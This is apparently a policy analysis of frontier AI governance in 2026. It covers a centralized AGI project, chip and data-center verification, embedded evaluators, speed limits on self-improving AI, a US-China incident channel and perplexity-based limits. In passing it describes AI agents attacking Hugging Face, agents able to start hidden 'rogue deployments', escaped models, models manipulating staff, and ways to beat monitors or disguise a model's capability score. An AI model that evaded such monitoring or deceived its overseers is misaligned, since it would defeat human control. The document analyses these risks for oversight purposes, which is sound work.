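Some proposals would have the government take over frontier AI development altogether. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government might be able to take over without formally nationalizing companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require firms to accept defense contracts. It can also control scarce supplies, perhaps including enough chips to prevent large training runs elsewhere. Lawyers dispute how far these powers go.

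The best argument for a single project in a future with misaligned AI is that it would end the race among American companies. The project could stop training at a danger threshold without the risk that a less careful American firm would take its place. Armstrong's model supports this argument, since disaster is much less likely with two teams than with five equally hostile ones. But the two remaining teams would be states, which may be far more hostile to each other than companies are. Congress could also reduce the domestic race by holding all companies to the same rules.

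Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it unclear how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling all Western compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might respond by centralizing its own work, and slowing down would be politically hard if Washington had justified the project as a way to beat China. Teams within the project might also compete with each other.

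The security case for a single project is similarly mixed. Suppose three companies each run a 20% risk that a foreign state steals their weights, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then about 49%. A single project with the same 20% risk would be much safer, and the government would probably protect it better. But it would also be a more attractive target than any of the three companies. If stronger attacks raised its risk to 50%, the advantage would be gone.

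Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the skill and the incentive to expose its failures or a hidden loyalty built into its models. The public would also have less access to advanced AI, because no rival company would be trying to sell it. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would do more harm than good, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

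Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more negative. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction. They rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and low-risk for misuse by people such as terrorists. They rate light regulation of private companies as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for war and authoritarian rule. By these ratings, a national project would reduce misuse but make war and authoritarian rule more likely, without making AI much easier to control. The ratings are their own judgments, and they prefer an internationally agreed halt to either option.

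Some opponents of state control reach a similar conclusion on economic grounds. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every technological revolution brings calls for central control of the technology. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is different. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy.

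The most important objection for misalignment is that in a classified project, evidence that a model is misaligned would be a state secret. Nuclear secrecy similarly made it hard for safety engineers to get accident data from the armed services. People who could spot the error would have no way to learn about it, and anyone who told them would risk prosecution.

### Safeguards for a centralized project

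Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but asks what would make it less dangerous. She interviewed experts and proposes seven safeguards:

1. **Reports that reach the top.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute and whenever a dangerous capability appears. Staff can also file a formal dissent through a representative who protects their identity, and a panel has to resolve it.
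2. **The power to pause.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, and longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people. The president can also order a stop.
3. **A civilian board.** Technical experts decide whether to train a larger model or give one more permissions. Congress makes their decisions binding.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the safety work is effective, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
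5. **A geopolitics division.** It follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of the weights or a threat of attack.
6. **A verification project.** It develops ways to check compliance with an international agreement, so that the government can change course.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board sets boundaries on what AI systems may do as they speed up research.

The pause rule is modeled on factories where any worker can stop the production line. A spy or an angry employee could use it to sabotage the project, so an initial pause would be short unless senior staff approved a longer one. The person who carries out a pause would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

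The board's approval would depend on a safety case before training, after the main training phase, before internal use and before each new permission. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that set up a project to win a race would therefore have to accept in advance that it might have to pause it. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the belief that China is close behind is both the reason for the project and the strongest argument against pausing it.

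Most of these safeguards also rely on insiders, though outsiders would have some limited access. Her board could include experts from independent groups such as METR, and a defense project would fall under an inspector general whose reports to Congress are published with sensitive details removed. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a broader test, under which it would be enough to reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

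Putting safeguards into law matters more than how a committee is designed. If a national project followed the Pentagon's practice of waiving AI requirements that aren't in a statute, a safety board that existed only by executive order could disappear within a month. Forethought warns that even a statute may not constrain a project with superhuman AI, so Congress would have to pass it before the project became powerful. Most of the seven safeguards would also work in private companies, and Congress could require them there without centralizing AI development.

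## Redesigning measures to work in both futures

Planners can often fix a measure that helps against China but fails against misaligned AI by adding the one thing it lacks. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that the two dangers depend on each other, because people can keep meaningful control over AI only if rival states are stable enough to build the institutions for it.

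| Measure | What it lacks in a misalignment future | A possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | A duty to spend the extra time on safety | A legal speed limit on AI that builds AI |
| Compute buildout | A way to see when a site starts dangerous work | Meters and chips that reveal the kind of work |
| Lighter safety rules | Outside knowledge of failures | Evaluators inside companies, with legal backing |
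| Rapid military adoption | Protection when a system fails | Backups and infrastructure that withstand AI accidents |
| Secrecy around laboratories | Warnings that reach outsiders | Evaluators, and an incident line to other governments |

Most of these additions exist only as proposals or early trials.

### Checks on chips and data centers

Verification lets a country slow down without having to trust its rival. Governments could already agree on limits, but the Institute for Progress expects that checking them today would take large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers. Better tools would allow narrower agreements that restrict the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone. The Institute describes four:

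| Tool | How it works | How a cheat might beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Data center meters | Devices record limited signals, such as power draw, that reveal the type of work | Shape the power draw so that training looks like customer service |
| Chip mechanisms | Secure hardware in the chip backs up claims about its use | Tamper with the chip |
| Spot checks | A system reruns a small sample of the work and compares the results | Run the forbidden work on undeclared machines |
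| AI inspectors | A trusted AI examines sensitive records, answers only whether the agreement was broken, then wipes its memory | Falsify the records or manipulate the inspector |

Spot checks suit a limit on very large training runs. If inspectors rerun a random 1% of all jobs, they have about a 99% chance of sampling at least one job from a forbidden run of 500 jobs, but only about a 39% chance if the run has 50. AI inspectors are especially weak in a misalignment future because they could be misaligned too.

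None of these tools can find an undeclared data center. The Institute therefore wants American intelligence agencies to track large stocks of foreign compute with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material.

By the Institute's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and most of the promising methods have no working prototype. No organization is responsible for getting the tools ready, so the Institute proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI, the federal AI evaluation center, would lead with industry. The consortium would decide what the tools must be able to check and by when, and fund the teams that build them.

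It would also set up testbeds, because researchers need hardware they are free to tamper with and break. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a suitable cluster might cost tens of millions. In one proposed contest, each team would get a small cluster of less than a megawatt and sign mock agreements with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught and to teams that proved others had cheated. A pilot data center would then combine the tools that survived the contest, and intelligence agencies would try to evade them. The precedent is Project Vela, in which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

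The tools may arrive too late. Under Mowshowitz's extrapolation, AI research would be fully automated in less than a year, and new chip designs usually take longer than that to reach most data centers. The Institute accepts that governments may want an agreement before the tools exist, in which case intelligence agencies would do much of the checking. Meters that attach to existing buildings are therefore a better first investment than mechanisms that require new chips, even if the meters reveal less.

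Officials could also use monitoring tools for surveillance. A record detailed enough to distinguish training from customer service could tell them which company is about to release a new model. The Institute also wants the Commerce Department to keep a registry of AI chips, which a government could use against a developer it disliked. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. Designers can reduce the danger by letting only a yes-or-no answer leave the building, and Congress can limit the registry to very large clusters and forbid other uses of the data. These limits also help in a rivalry future, because neither Beijing nor Washington will accept a device that might carry secrets to the other.

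### Evaluators inside the companies

Meters can show that a company is training a model but not whether the model is misaligned. Outsiders need to see the work itself to judge that. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Their access would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, long before a release.

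Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

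METR's reports of November 5 show how far this independence goes. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, including its doubts about the early warning threshold. But its researchers thought that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation.

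Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks such arrangements will fail because the companies choose their own evaluators. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, he argues, the money will come from people who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers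 METR too small and too dependent, and says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The published disagreement about the threshold is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. But it is only one case, and the disagreement did Anthropic little harm because METR agreed that the risk was low. Karpf's point about revocable access still holds, because a company can give evaluators generous access until they find something that would delay a valuable model.

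Pay is the easiest part to fix. Six evaluators at $400,000 a year each would cost $2.4 million a year, and a government could collect that from the companies as a fee. A regulator could choose the evaluators, appoint them for fixed terms and bar them from joining the company for some time afterward. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. That would answer part of the objection if the law also stopped the company from choosing them. The White House Accord calls only for companies to promise that they will use outside auditors.

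In a rivalry future, the main drawback of embedded evaluators is that more people know a laboratory's secrets. A few vetted people add little risk, and they may notice weak security that insiders have come to accept.

### Speed limits on AI that builds AI

Evaluators need time to find problems, and companies need time to fix them. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

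In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limits, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic is also delaying the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, a weak sign that investors did not expect the limits to cost much.

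Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic, six such waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research 25% faster, a 14-day wait loses about three days of progress. The table shows the same calculation for six generations.

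| Waiting period | Delay if all capabilities research stops | Delay if each new model would make research 25% faster | Delay if each would double its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days | 270 days |

Only a legally required wait that stopped all capabilities research would gain the year or more that Amodei hopes for. But a required wait also gives evaluators a chance to find a flaw before a misaligned model helps to build its successor, so 90 days of testing are valuable even if they delay the frontier by only 18 days.

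The table is also relevant to the rivalry future. The Institute for Progress estimates an eight-month American lead, or roughly 240 days. A 90-day wait that applied only to American companies would use up less than half of that lead over six generations if each model made research 25% faster, but more than all of it if each model doubled the speed of research. The faster automated research becomes, the more a speed limit depends on a longer lead or a similar limit in China.

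Amodei therefore combines his limits with support for three bills on chips, which Mowshowitz (2026) identifies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with federal law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low.

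### A direct line to Beijing

A speed limit in both countries would need an agreement, and for now Beijing and Washington have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. On September 25, 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both a day later in nearly the same words, but used "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

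The channel is meant for serious incidents involving a country's own models. On November 12 it was still in development, as were plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on November 10 that the dialogue would also cover human oversight and how to assess models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). On November 17 the next round of talks was still due that month, and nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The Shenzhen summit on November 19 produced an agreement on basic safeguards but no published rules for the channel.

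The line could matter most in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where the players' advice on China depended on who was to blame. A quick message, backed by technical evidence, that an escaped Chinese model was responsible could keep an accident from starting a war. It would also help other countries contain the model.

But a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. News of the Medicare breach took almost three months to reach Australia, a friendly country. A hotline to Beijing would be no faster unless companies had to monitor their agents and report to Washington within days. A state could also blame a deliberate attack on a runaway model, so an alert should come with logs that the other side can check. Both governments could agree on a simple threshold for alerts, such as any unauthorized entry by an AI agent into a system in the other country.

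The Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to go further and produce joint guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress. The two sides could also discuss which verification tools each would accept. Shared guidelines have a precedent in the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Resilience and the cost of accidents

Warnings help most when the country that receives them can withstand the attack. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise had three priorities for preparation, which were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan. All three would help whether the attacker was a foreign state or an escaped model.

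Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy applies the same idea to the race to AGI. They worry that states will race recklessly if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive coming second and would have less reason to hurry.

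The race model of Abraham and colleagues shows how this could work. In the earlier example, a country that accelerates alone gains 24 before the shared cost of catastrophe. If resilience raises the second country's outcome from 20 to 50, that gain falls to 15. At a shared cost of 20, a country that expects its rival to hold back should accelerate without the added resilience, but should hold back with it.

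The strategy is weaker against a country's own misaligned AI because it deliberately avoids restricting the pace of progress. Its military half could also alarm a rival that can't tell a countermeasure from preparation for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. This addresses both problems but needs cooperation from Beijing.

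*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a July RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), gives competitive governments a selfish reason to prevent accidents. Jackson adopts a description of the AI contest as five races: to build AGI, to use AI in the economy, to lead the global AI market, to gain military power from AI and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Each race yields benefits over many years, and accidents reduce them. Drawing on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, he expects accidents to be a permanent feature of complex systems that contain AI agents. A country's success therefore depends on its net benefit after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

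Jackson compares four futures, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In the two middle ones, he imagines a runner-up that gets AI later than the winner but has 5% lower accident costs, and the runner-up ends up ahead. The table illustrates his reasoning with invented figures, in which both countries gain 100 a year from AI and the runner-up starts two years late.

| Future | Winner's accident costs per year | Winner's net result per year | Runner-up's net result per year | When the runner-up takes the lead |
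|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
| Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |
| Large net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | From the start, though both lose |

A small advantage in safety therefore changes the outcome only when accidents wipe out most of the benefits. If AI turns out to be mostly harmless, being first matters far more. Jackson accepts that resilience is less critical in the better futures, but he thinks it still helps a leader pay off its huge development costs before rivals catch up.

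The argument depends on the runner-up getting the same benefits, the winner not using its head start to shut the others out, and accidents mainly harming the country that causes them. In the worse futures, a careless country's accidents spread across borders and harm careful countries too. All four futures also stop short of human extinction. If people permanently lost control of AI, a careful country would have no later chance to catch up. The paper is most useful for persuading officials who care mainly about competition, because they can accept its argument without believing in catastrophe.

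Resilience measures also have deadlines. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, leaving American defenders about four months to prepare. It proposes a three-year effort to use frontier AI to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software, and $80 million a year for an early-warning system for new pathogens. Repairing a software flaw permanently closes it to every attacker, human or AI. Defending against biological attacks is harder because attackers mainly need knowledge, which AI supplies quickly, while defenders need factories and stockpiles. With better defenses, governments would also not need to slow AI down until the risk was higher.

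### Authority built before it is needed

Speed limits, hotlines and evaluators all require officials who understand what they are told. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments build this ability now and postpone most decisions about how to regulate. They start from five assumptions:

1. Transformative AI might arrive within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
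3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance because of its importance to national security.
5. Institutions take so long to build that waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

Winter and Bullock reject two simpler approaches, relying on markets and strict precaution. Markets give companies some reason to be careful, but they handle risks to the public badly. Strict precaution may drive development to countries with less oversight, and it gives little guidance about what to regulate while the risks are still uncertain. Winter and Bullock instead propose measures including reporting duties, whistleblower protection, information sharing with allies, legal definitions that regulators can update, government capacity to test models before release, and voluntary security standards. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost,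 and they expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

Two bills in Congress would begin to create such a system. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on the risks of models that companies use internally, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that show an unprompted ability to speed up AI research substantially. The Institute for Progress finds that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. It also wants CAISI to grow to at least 184 people, some of them posted inside the companies, with a direct line to a senior official.

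This is close to no-regret, since a government that knows more can respond better to a rival and to an escaped model. Its weak point is acting on that knowledge, because a well-staffed agency can watch a danger grow while its political superiors decide not to use its powers. Officials may also be tempted to use flexible powers to punish a company for other reasons, and mandatory testing would be more than a negligible burden if it delayed releases. Congress could reduce the risks of inaction and misuse by stating in advance which findings trigger which response and setting an expiry date for any emergency power. That would give up some of the flexibility Winter and Bullock value, but without defined triggers the powers may never be used.

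### Race measures with a safety label

The easiest redesign only adds a paragraph about safety to the proposal, without changing what the measure does. A simple test for this is to delete every mention of misalignment and see whether the measure would do the same things. If it would, its supporters have to defend it on grounds of competition or growth.

The Institute for Progress argues for faster data center construction partly because local opposition could weaken America's position in talks with China about automated research. Its plan would give special zones faster permits and have developers pay for power and negotiate benefits with host communities. The plan would be the same without the argument about China, whereas a verifiable data center would lose its main purpose. The plan may be good policy, but it offers no protection against a misaligned model.

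Two of Amodei's three chip bills would do the same things in a world where AI was perfectly safe. The MATCH Act would push allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on exports of the most advanced chips into law. The third, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for advanced chips, mainly to stop smuggling. The same checks could later help verify a limit on large training runs without relying on anyone's good intentions.

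A package that looks balanced can also turn out to be a race measure if its parts take effect at different times. Export controls can take effect within weeks, whereas a speed limit needs a regulator, definitions and probably litigation. If Congress passes the controls first, companies gain a lead without taking on any duties, and the strongest supporters of the controls lose their reason to vote for the rest. One remedy is to put both in the same act and make companies' benefits depend on meeting their duties, for example by denying a fast permit to any data center that hasn't installed its meters. Such a bill would be harder to pass, because people who want only the lead would have to accept the limits too.

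## Judging a whole package and knowing when to revise it

Governments adopt security measures in packages, and one measure can stop another from working. For example, a verified limit on AI training requires inspectors, but strict secrecy around laboratories may keep them out. Planners who score each measure separately miss such conflicts, so they also need to score the package as a whole.

### A ledger for the lead

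Suppose a country is 12 months ahead of its rival. Chip export controls add 6 months, but the rival speeds up and wins back 4, which leaves a lead of 14 months. In a rivalry future, the whole lead is useful. In a misalignment future, the lead helps only if developers spend some of it on safety, and they may spend none if lighter rules and fast military adoption reward them for speed. The table extends this invented example to five packages.

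| Package | Lead in months | Months spent on safety | Lead left afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Chip controls | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Chip controls, lighter rules and fast military adoption | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Chip controls and a legal speed limit | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| A legal speed limit | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The controls add two months to the lead in every package that includes them. Those months do nothing against misalignment under lighter rules, but they make a third of the safety work possible under a speed limit. A government that refuses to let its lead fall below 8 months would accept the speed limit only if it came with the controls, so neither measure can be judged properly without the other.

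Theft can change the totals as much as the controls do. If the rival has a 20% chance of stealing the best model and wiping out the lead, the expected lead falls from 14 months to 11.2. Halving the chance of theft would bring back 1.4 months, almost as much as the 1.6 months the controls add after accounting for the same 20% risk. The ledger leaves out the safety tests that a rival may skip in a hurry. A longer lead also doesn't protect anyone from an AI system that escapes in another country.

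Five measures can form 32 packages, too many to score carefully. A planner can instead score the full package and then score it again with each measure removed in turn. If the score improves when a measure is removed, that measure does harm in this package, even if it looks good by itself.

### Published estimates of catastrophe

How much the months of safety work are worth depends on how likely misalignment is to cause a disaster. Researchers have tried to estimate this in several ways. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the question into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for experts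 and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate, reported in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

| Who | What the figure measures | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI that seeks power | 2070 | 5%, later raised to above 10% |
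| Surveyed AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power because people cannot control AI | None | 10% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI in any way | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI in any way | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |

Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so his figure is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The survey and the tournament took place well before the incidents of 2026. The wording of a question also affects the estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or permanent loss of power from AI without mentioning control, the median fell to 5%, although this broader question should have produced a figure at least as high.

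For several reasons, these numbers can't be validly compared with the 25% at which the best choice changed in the first regret table. Hubinger's 10% is below that threshold, but this doesn't show that acceleration is the better choice.

The 25% was the probability of a misalignment future, which need not end in extinction. If a third of such futures did, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a 30% chance of a misalignment future. The difference can be larger. Carlsmith put only 5% on catastrophe but 40% on one of the earlier steps, that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still want to use. That step is close to the "alignment is hard" column of the later table, in which acceleration was the better choice only if the probability that alignment is hard was below about 32%.

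The threshold also depends on the invented losses. If the loss from acceleration were 1,000 instead of 60, to reflect extinction, and the loss from safety conditions were still 30, the threshold would drop to about 1%. The superforecasters' estimate would then be below the threshold, and all the others would be above it.

Finally, an estimate already includes a guess about what governments will do. In the earlier example, an expert who expected safety conditions would report 20%, even though acceleration would raise the chance to 35%. A planner who compared that 20% with 25% would accelerate, which would make the estimate wrong. Amodei similarly objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". Planners need two estimates from each expert, one for each policy, but almost nobody publishes them in that form.

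### Signs that should change the choice

The estimates differ by a factor of 25 or more, so a government should expect to revise its package as evidence arrives. Five signs are directly relevant to the choice of package.

| Sign | Who can observe it | What a change would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in compute | Export officials, intelligence agencies, research firms such as Rhodium Group | A wider gap makes it less risky to slow down |
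| Safety's share of staff and compute | The company, and evaluators inside it | A falling share means that developers are spending the lead on speed |
| Incidents for each million monitored runs | Companies, victims, and agencies that receive reports | A rising rate calls for stricter limits |
| How much AI research AI does | The company, and evaluators inside it | A sharp rise leaves less time to test each model |
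| What rivals say and do | Diplomats and intelligence agencies | Real restraint abroad makes restraint at home cheaper |

Developers have started to publish some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. The company wants outside evaluators to monitor the same figures. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

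Outside readers matter because a company can misread its own data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

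Some signs are also getting harder to read. According to the title of a November study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". If a test stops distinguishing a safe model from a dangerous one, planners should count that as a warning sign, because the danger could be growing without the test showing it.

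Raw incident counts can mislead. If a company finds 10 incidents in 100 million runs one year and 20 in 400 million the next, the count has doubled even though the rate has halved. A government that punished the higher count would teach companies to look less carefully for incidents. Rivals' statements are also weak evidence until their spending, construction or safety rules change.

A government should not rewrite its national strategy because of one alarming figure. If each of the five signs had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 41% of years, but two or more would do so in only 8%. A government could therefore order an investigation after one sign and restrict development after two, much as the officers in 1980 checked other sensors before believing NORAD's screens. It makes sense to restrict development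 after a single sign if it is as severe as an escaped model that nobody can shut down.

### The dispute over perplexity

For a sign to trigger action, governments or companies have to agree in advance on what they will measure and what they will do. The Institute for Progress favors this "if-then" approach partly because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on a threshold. Those who expect slow progress would not expect to reach it.

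On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a specific measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which he considers a good guide to general intelligence. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

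perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

*p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If *p* were always 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, and he expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well at that point. He therefore wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

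OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the measure, but it is fair about the missing penalties.

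Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes these drawbacks and gives his figures.

The first drawback Kaplan gives is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models improve through rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own curve also supports Kaplan's point, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of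 Intelligence* (2026) notes how little the score changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the score look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a strong model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. A less obvious trick would be to teach a model with a log-perplexity of 0.68 to give a one-in-a-million chance to tokens that make up 1% of the text, which would raise its score to about 0.81. The model would seem well short of Pachocki's danger zone, but a little more training could restore its real ability.

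His last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is difficult even if everyone is honest. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of one in a million, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 14. Their perplexities are about 4.0 and 2.7, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Without that correction, a common limit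 would constrain Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to object, but its point about reinforcement learning holds regardless.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but would still welcome a limit, preferably with a third party as referee. Auditors could read the training code and use extra training to try to recover hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues worry most that during any freeze on training, unused methods could build up and later cause a sudden jump in AI abilities. The risk is greater because a rival could steal those methods, so they would also limit research on pretraining methods.

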